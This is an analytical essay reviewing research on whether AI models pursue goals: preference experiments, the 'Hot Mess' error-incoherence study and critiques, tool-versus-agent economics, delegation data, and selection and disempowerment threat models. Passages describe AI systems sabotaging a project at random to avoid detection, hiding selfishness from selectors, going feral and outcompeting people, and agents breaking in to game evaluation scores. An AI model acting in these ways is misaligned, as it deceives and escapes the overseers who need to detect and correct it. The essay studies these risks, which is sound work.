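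Each model wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The model had ranked this outcome high in one version of the prompt and low in the other. Three other models judged the two entries without knowing which was which. The prize made no detectable difference. Across 8,400 pairs, the entry with the preferred prize won 51.2% of the decided comparisons, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.7% to 53.6%.

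Entries won 76.8% of the time when the prompt urged the model to make an effort, which suggests that the models had not already been doing their best and that the judges could recognise better work. Models also did worse work when the prize would fund something harmful, winning only 40.5% of comparisons with entries written for no prize. They could therefore respond to consequences, at least to ones that developers had probably trained them to avoid.

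Zhou and Ackerman have not shown that the preferences never matter, because writing an essay gives a model few chances to make anything happen, and the model may treat the sponsor's promise as fiction. Still, a person who cared strongly about a cause would presumably write a better essay if doing so would fund it. Unless similar tests on agents give different results, the rankings look more like consistent opinions than goals.

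### Bias, variance and the hot mess

Another way to look for unintended goals is to examine a model's mistakes. If a model were pursuing the wrong goal, we might expect it to go wrong in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used a standard result from statistics to measure this:

error = bias² + variance.

Here the error is the average squared distance from the right answer over many attempts at the same question. Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their average. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance.

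Imagine three models that estimate a quantity and are always off by exactly 3:

| Model's answers | Average mistake | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 too high | 3 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 too high or 3 too low, equally often | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 3 too high three times in four, otherwise 3 too low | 1.5 | 2.25 | 6.75 | 9 | 0.75 |

All three are equally inaccurate, but only the first makes the same mistake every time.

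Hägele and colleagues applied this idea to Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, adapting the formula as needed. The models answered multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, tried to fix bugs in real software, and answered questions about AI safety. The researchers usually collected at least 30 attempts at each question. For the software tasks, they recorded which tests each attempt passed, so a model that failed the same tests every time had low incoherence.

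The clearest finding was that incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Harder questions usually lead to longer reasoning, so to control for difficulty, the researchers also split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half was markedly more incoherent, although about equally accurate. Giving the models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in all of them except Claude Sonnet 4.

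Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions. On easy questions, their remaining errors were also less incoherent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed about the same or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Larger networks imitated it better, but their bias fell faster than their variance, so a larger share of the remaining error was incoherent. The researchers conclude that advanced AI may be more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

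Averaging several attempts reduces variance. If a model is 3 too high or 3 too low equally often, the average of nine independent answers has a variance of 1 instead of 9, but averaging doesn't reduce the error of a model that is always 3 too high. Averaging also can't correct an action that an agent has already taken and can't undo, such as deleting a database.

Critics replied that incoherence measures the make-up of a model's errors, not how many there are. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its incoherence is almost 1, but it is nearly always right, so nobody should find the figure reassuring. The critic also complains that incoherence stayed level or fell in most of the experiments on size, and that small networks which fail for lack of ability are weak evidence of what a capable system would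 be inclined to do.

One of the researchers replied in the discussion of that critique that inconsistent errors would still be preferable, because any unintended goal would be less likely to stay the same across copies of a model or over time. The researcher also disputed the critic's count of the experiments, but agreed that greater intelligence has no simple relationship with incoherence. This reply defends the measure as a description of failures, but the measure leaves out successes. A system that overcomes every obstacle to its assigned target shows goal pursuit most clearly, yet makes no errors to analyse.

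*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* disputes the finding about reasoning length. A long chain of plausible reasoning may justify more of the possible answers to a question than a short chain can. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of the question, not the model. Splitting the attempts at each question in half controls for difficulty but doesn't rule out this explanation.

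Hägele and colleagues accepted some of the criticism. They now write "error incoherence" to make the narrower meaning clear, and in their revised blog post they call its relationship with intelligence inconsistent. They also acknowledge that the method needs a known right answer, which limits what it can reveal about open-ended or hidden goals.

### Whether goals are there to be measured

All these experiments assume there is a fact about which goal a model pursues. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure this objectively. Their main example is a mouse that runs through a maze towards some cheese. It may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just relief from hunger. We could swap the cheddar for mozzarella to test one of these descriptions, but other, finer descriptions would always fit everything we had seen.

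They also describe a maze with no cheese, where every route is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse that wanders at random is behaving optimally. The measure that Everitt and colleagues use would give zero divided by zero here, because a mouse using its full abilities would achieve no more than one moving at random. If there is a second mouse, each mouse's best move may depend on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation quickly becomes too large to carry out.

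Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside a system doesn't solve the problem, because different mechanisms can produce the same goal-directed behaviour. The work they criticise includes *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024), which counts behaviour as goal-directed if it is nearly the best possible for many simple rewards. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained classifiers to identify a network's task from its weights. The classifiers did no better than chance.

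This experiment seems weaker than their argument about the cheese. Someone could probably have identified each network's task by giving it a few points to sort, so each network had a definite task even though the classifiers couldn't find it in the weights. Arghal and colleagues instead read a model's activity while it worked, which is perhaps an easier source of information, and they could locate its target approximately.

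The argument about the cheese shows that no experiment can single out one correct description of a goal, but we often don't need one. To predict whether a mouse will cross an electrified floor for cheddar, we can put cheddar on the other side and watch. The problem is more serious for a model that might want either to help its users or to get high ratings from them, because both goals would lead to the same action in almost every test, and the rare exceptions may be the cases we care about most. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest watching how systems behave in realistic simulations, without first deciding what their goals are. They are also open to treating existing measures as useful tools if researchers state their assumptions, which fits the behaviourist sense of wanting.

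### Scattered errors and borrowed goals

A model can have a goal and still make inconsistent errors, as when a beginner at archery aims at the bullseye and hits all around it. In the table, the model with an incoherence of 1 is exactly right on average. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* suggests that many errors in long runs happen because a model loses track of something it read much earlier, while its values stay the same. Researchers could test this by repeating the forgotten information just before the decision and checking whether the error disappears.

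A hidden goal could even make errors look more inconsistent. Suppose a system has the goal of sabotaging a project but acts on it in only one attempt in a hundred, chosen at random to avoid detection. It is off by 10 on that attempt and exactly right on the others. Its average mistake is 0.1, so the bias squared is 0.01, while the total error is 1, which makes its incoherence 0.99. One of the *Hot Mess* researchers argued that a deceptive system would show up as bias, but that holds only if it misbehaves most of the time. Errors can also be consistent without a goal. A model that has learned the wrong date for a battle will repeat it in every attempt.

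The tests with blocks, mazes and investment funds have a different limit, because the researchers supplied the goal. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the model would pursue any goal if the prompt were blank, or that it would resist a change of goal halfway through.

Zhou and Ackerman came closest to testing whether a model has a goal of its own, but their models could influence the prize only by writing well. A stronger test would give an agent a long job and a chance to do that job less well in order to bring about something it ranks highly. Researchers would then change the job and the wording several times to see whether the agent kept taking that chance.

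## Whether goal-free systems are built and keep their share of resources

The AI systems people build and use will depend mostly on what customers will pay for and how developers choose between designs, so even a perfect test for hidden goals wouldn't let us predict them.

### Advice and action

Holden Karnofsky described the difference between a tool and an agent as a single step in a program. Both work out which action would do most to increase some quantity. A tool then shows the answer to a person, while an agent carries out the action. Google Maps, for example, scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and it has no reason to trick a driver into taking it. Karnofsky thought very capable AI could work the same way, and that such a tool would be far safer than an agent.

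In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first posted in 2016, the pseudonymous writer Gwern quotes this proposal and predicts that agents will drive such tools out of the market. Having a person approve each action slows the work, and the delay matters more as the AI improves. Suppose an AI takes nine hours to analyse a set of contracts and a lawyer takes one hour to check the result. Removing the lawyer saves 10% of the time. If a better AI needs only six minutes, removing the lawyer makes the work eleven times as fast.

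People who work with AI systems may also stop contributing anything useful. In "advanced chess", where humans play with the help of programs, the human partners were at first an advantage. From around 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as a slip of the mouse.

Gwern also expects agents to become more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose what to learn from. For instance, a trial that analyses its results as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the observations that a trial of fixed size would need. An agent can also choose to only answer questions, so the best possible agent must be at least as good as the best possible tool.

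That last argument has little bearing on the agents people can actually buy, because it assumes, as Gwern admits, an agent with enough data to learn when acting is a mistake. A customer's agent can still delete a database that a perfect agent would have left alone. Gwern's whole case is also about the ability to act, which doesn't require a lasting goal. The trial follows a stopping rule that somebody wrote beforehand, and a goal-free model can do the thinking inside a scaffold that does the acting. So Gwern gives a good reason to expect companies to take people out of the loop, but a weaker one to expect that the models will pursue anything once the job is done.

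Genewein and colleagues, who work mainly at Google DeepMind, similarly think that a superintelligent system could in theory answer questions without pursuing goals, but that the most impactful systems will probably be fully autonomous agents, because human oversight takes time and money. They add that a system that receives fewer corrections relies more on its internal objectives. If training has given a system a slightly wrong objective, frequent corrections may hide the fault for years, but it will show once the system acts autonomously.

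*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page from the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It*, says companies want agents because agents make business sense and users ask for them. Developers have already responded to this pressure. *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, another page from the supplement, mentions that some AI models acted a bit lazy and that the companies retrained them to push harder.

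In a 2025 survey by Severin Field, the answers of 111 AI experts fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, so many had formed a view without knowing one of the main premises of the standard argument. The survey measures only opinion, and records of how people use AI are better evidence of what they will build.

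### How much people delegate

OpenAI offers ChatGPT, which mostly holds conversations, and Codex, which can inspect files, run commands and produce documents by itself. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares how much people used each in the four weeks before 11 June 2026, measured in output tokens, which are the tokens a model generates.

| Users | Share who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens |
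|---|---|---|
| Individuals | under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organisations | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's own staff | almost all | 99.8% |

These figures imply that, among individuals, the average Codex user generated at least about 20 times as many tokens with Codex as the average ChatGPT user did with ChatGPT. The change has also been quick. In August 2025, almost none of organisations' users used Codex, according to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026). Codex's weekly users increased more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share of individual Codex users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold.

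Tokens are a poor measure of how much people hand over to AI, though. An agent that repairs a program may generate thousands of lines, while a conversation that persuades someone to change careers may be short. The two products also overlap, since about 40% of Codex's turns used no outside tool and 22% of ChatGPT's used one. OpenAI's staff have unlimited use of Codex and know it unusually well. Johnston and colleagues, who all work for OpenAI or did the research as its paid contractors, accept that the company isn't typical, but think it may show what will happen elsewhere once cost and unfamiliarity no longer limit use.

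Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that collaborative use, in which Claude complements the user's own abilities, had increased slightly since November. The news site PPC Land reports that it rose from 52% to 53% of conversations on Claude's website. If every improvement in AI led people to hand over more work, we would expect that share to fall.

But such a figure leaves out the many users who were moving to other products. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much Claude decided for itself. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, its agent for programming, than in its chat and office products. About two-thirds of the gap arose because people delegated more on the same kinds of task. A typical blog post took 13 rounds of discussion in chat or the office product and a single instruction in Claude Code. The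 gap was still 0.26 points when Anthropic compared only conversations that used its Sonnet models. A model's autonomy therefore depends partly on the product around it, which a company can change without retraining the model.

People still keep some kinds of decision for themselves. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people usually made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it. But people also delegate consequential tasks. Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) reports that researchers at Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere found such delegation in more than half of the roughly 250,000 Claude conversations they studied.

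These records are strong evidence against the idea that people will be content with systems that only give advice, but they don't show that people are choosing systems with lasting goals. Someone who asks an agent to build a website wants it to keep working until the website is finished, and probably wants it to stop then. But even a goal that lasts for only one task can cause serious trouble, as in the Hugging Face break-in, which METR attributed mainly to the agents' interest in how the evaluation scored them.

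### Agents inside the laboratories

AI companies use their own products more heavily than almost anyone else, so they may show early what other firms will do. In an August 2025 survey, Anthropic staff said they used Claude in 60% of their work, but most thought they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of it. They spent a lot of time supervising Claude and checking its work.

By June 2026, Claude was writing about 80% of Anthropic's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and the share has risen since. The Next Web also describes an internal test of whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, within fifteen months AI models went from reproducing about 20% of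 the published results in one benchmark to nearly all of them.

Research has not sped up in proportion. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. If researchers had spent all their time writing code, a model that instantly wrote 80% of it would have made them five times as fast. Deciding what to build, waiting for experiments and checking the results evidently take up much of their time. By Gwern's reasoning, the company now has the most to gain from automating those steps.

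The test of research judgement matters more here than the amount of code, because a model that picks the next experiment influences the plan itself, while one that writes a function on request carries out somebody else's. A model could pick experiments well without any goal of its own, by predicting which ones will work. But the more of these choices people accept without checking, the less likely they are to notice if the model does have a goal.

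### Breeding for usefulness

Drexler agrees that AI systems are under strong selection, but thinks it favours usefulness rather than survival. Wild animals evolved to preserve themselves because only survivors reproduce. AI developers keep the parameters that reduce errors on training tasks, the designs that learn efficiently, and the products that people like. None of this directly rewards a system for continuing to exist. He compares the process to the breeding of dairy cattle, which produce far more milk than their wild ancestors but depend on people for care.

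Drexler also doubts that AI development involves anything like an individual animal. A single product may use dozens of models, each only briefly. Copies of a model can pool what they learn without any one copy needing to last. A company can therefore have its AI remember a customer's preferences for ten years without giving the AI a reason to care about its own survival.

This is a good argument against assuming that AI will have an animal's drives, but a weaker one for expecting AI to be goal-free. Shepherds have bred sheepdogs to be useful, and a sheepdog is useful because it keeps bringing the flock back together, however the sheep scatter. A trained one also stops when the shepherd whistles. Selection for usefulness can produce very persistent goal pursuit. Whether it also produces an animal that can be called off depends on whether the breeders care about that and can test for it.

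Among the ways Drexler thinks AI could still acquire goals, he seems to most fear economic pressure on companies and the AI they run. But he worries more that AI will become extremely good at giving people what they appear to want and so weaken their judgement and abilities, which would result from selection for usefulness working as intended.

### A model of competition between AI systems

Someone might accept that most AI systems are harmless tools today and still expect the others to take over in time, because they grow faster. A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose goal-pursuing systems start with 1% of the computing power and money that AI systems use, and goal-free tools have the other 99%. In each cycle, which could be a year or a generation of products, the resources of the goal-pursuing systems grow by a factor 10% larger. If those of the tools grow by a factor of 1.2,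 for example, those of the goal-pursuing systems grow by a factor of 1.32. After *n* cycles, the ratio of goal-pursuing systems' resources to tools' resources is

(1 / 99) × 1.1<sup>*n*</sup>.

The two groups are equal when 1.1<sup>*n*</sup> = 99, which gives *n* = ln 99 / ln 1.1, or about 48.2. The goal-pursuing systems therefore pass one half in the 49th cycle. If the tools have the 10% advantage instead, the same calculation runs the other way:

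| Cycles | Goal-pursuing share if those systems grow faster | Goal-pursuing share if tools grow faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| 25 | 9.9% | 0.09% |
| 49 | 51.9% | 0.009% |
| 72 | 90.6% | 0.001% |

A smaller starting share would not delay goal-pursuing systems for long. If they began with 0.1% of resources instead of 1%, they would still pass one half after 73 cycles. The size of their growth advantage matters much more. If they began with 1% but grew only 1% faster than goal-free systems, they would need 462 cycles, which would give people many chances to change the rules.

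The outcome therefore depends on which kind of system grows faster, which the model doesn't settle. Apart from programs that copy themselves, an AI system usually gets more computing power only when someone decides to provide it. Suppose goal-pursuing systems do 10% more work for the same money, but users expect mishaps to destroy 15% of its value. By users' estimate, each pound spent on these systems buys 1.1 × 0.85 = 0.935 times as much as a pound spent on tools. If users shift their spending in proportion each cycle, the ratio of goal-pursuing systems to tools halves about every ten cycles, even though goal-pursuing systems do more work per pound.

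Livestock show that something can do well when people provide for it, even if it would do badly alone. Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that people and their livestock now make up more than 96% of the weight of all mammals on Earth. A dairy cow would compete poorly in the wild, but farmers feed it because they want milk.

Developers can also reverse the result by removing goal-pursuing systems. If these systems have a 10% growth advantage, their share would stop growing if developers found and withdrew just over 9% of them in each cycle. That sounds achievable if the goals are easy to detect, but it may not be if the systems have learned to hide them, because present methods for finding hidden goals are weak. A falling share doesn't guarantee safety, because even a few goal-pursuing systems could include a dangerous one, as in the calculation with 1,000 systems.

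The most serious problem for the optimistic version is that users also compete with each other. Suppose companies that use agents start with 20% of an industry's revenue and grow 2% faster per cycle than companies that insist on tools. Even if no company ever switches, the companies that use agents will have half the revenue after about 70 cycles. Users' preference for tools therefore sustains demand for tools only while those users keep their share of revenue.

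A government could prevent this by requiring everyone to use tools, so that no company gained by switching. RAND, an American research organisation, has modelled such a "Tool World", which restricts AI to assisting people. It compares this with an "Agent World", in which AI systems can work at least as well as people and replicate themselves. The restriction would have to cover nearly all competitors, because exempt companies would have the advantage described above.

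### Competition between companies

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects this sort of competition to produce AI that is dangerous as well as autonomous. He argues that natural selection needs only variation among systems, a way for traits to persist in later systems, and differences in how well systems spread, and that AI development has all three. He also argues that selection tends to favour selfishness, by which he means that a system promotes its own interests with little regard for people.

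In Hendrycks's story of how this happens, one company tells its agent never to break the law, and a less scrupulous rival tells its agent not to get caught. If an illegal shortcut would earn either company £1 million, with a 5% chance of a £10 million fine, the law-abiding agent gains nothing, while the rival's agent gains £500,000 on average. The rival can then afford more agents, and other companies copy its design. As the agents do well, people check them less often and eventually give them bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Hendrycks concludes that even if some developers build agents that care about people, others will build agents that care less, and those agents will outcompete the more caring ones.

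Raising the chance of the fine from 5% to 10% would remove the shortcut's average advantage, and above 10% the law-abiding agent would do better. Hendrycks recommends regulation and other institutions to counteract selection, so his argument is best read as a prediction about badly regulated competition. Competition between countries is harder to regulate because no world government exists to impose the fine. Genewein and colleagues discuss the view that states which refuse powerful technologies tend to lose influence to states that adopt them.

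Boudry and Friederich reply that Hendrycks's three conditions are too weak to support his conclusion. Dog breeding satisfies all three, yet it has produced many meek and obedient breeds. The outcome depends on who decides which individuals reproduce. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its breeding. AI is domesticated in this sense because people decide which models to train, copy and release, and they would make few successors to a model that harmed its owners.

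They don't equate domesticated with safe. People have bred fighting dogs, and an army might select AI for lethality. They also agree with Hendrycks that selection would favour whatever helped a system to spread if AI systems "went feral", meaning that they copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money. Human preferences would then no longer protect people.

A clever system could work out which traits the people selecting it want and pretend to have them. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system would need to be selfish already to have a reason to hide its selfishness, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. This is a good reply to Hendrycks, who tries to derive selfishness from selection. It is less reassuring in general, because ordinary training might create a lasting goal in some other way, as Christiano fears, and that goal could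 give the system a reason to deceive.

The idea of domestication also assumes that the breeders are human. To illustrate human control, Boudry and Friederich say that GPT-4 did not bring about its own successor. People still decide when to train a new model, but Claude now writes most of the code at the company that trains its successors, and it increasingly helps choose the experiments. If AI comes to select the training data, design the tests and recommend which version to release, the people who approve the release will control reproduction only to the extent that they understand what they are approving.

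### Losing influence without a takeover

Hendrycks's story still ends with selfish AI systems that resist control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future even if AI systems never coordinated to seek power. Companies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think a less visible reason matters more: these institutions can't function without human work. For example, a state funded by taxes on its citizens' wages has to keep those citizens reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate, but it would have much less reason to do so if its taxes came from AI companies.

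Competition drives the process. A company that insists on human review of every decision loses to one that doesn't, and investors move their money to the winner. Young people stop learning skills they expect AI to have soon, which makes AI more necessary. The companies that gain can spend some of the money lobbying against rules that would slow the process, so people can't count on politics to correct the economy.

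Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose their share of influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. The relative kind could be hard to notice. Suppose people receive 90% of all income and AI-run businesses keep 10%, and people's income grows by 3% a year while the businesses' income grows by 15%. After 30 years, people are about 2.4 times as rich, but their share has fallen from 90% to 25%. Most would probably feel that things were going well. But if they and the businesses want the same land or electricity, the businesses can now outbid them.

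This argument holds even if step 2 of the standard argument is false. The AI that replaces a manager could be a goal-free predictor that recommends prices and suppliers, with a few lines of code to carry out the recommendations. The steady push towards profit would come from the company and its market. Kulveit and colleagues therefore say that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent the outcome. In this case, people compete for resources with AI-run organisations, which can happen even if no AI model has the goal of acquiring resources.

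History gives some reason for doubt. Labour has received around 60% of national income in the United States for more than a century, through repeated waves of automation. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people free to move to harder ones, whereas AI may be able to do nearly all mental work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that such gradual accounts also assume AI progress continues without interruption. It has so far, but war, regulation or public anger could interrupt it, and a slow process gives people more time to react than a sudden takeover would.

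People's ability to react depends on what they still own. In the growth model, tools can keep their share of resources when competing with goal-pursuing systems because users prefer tools and pay for them. People who live on wages lose the ability to pay if AI takes their jobs, but people who own shares in AI companies, or receive a guaranteed part of the profits, could keep paying for the kind of AI they want.
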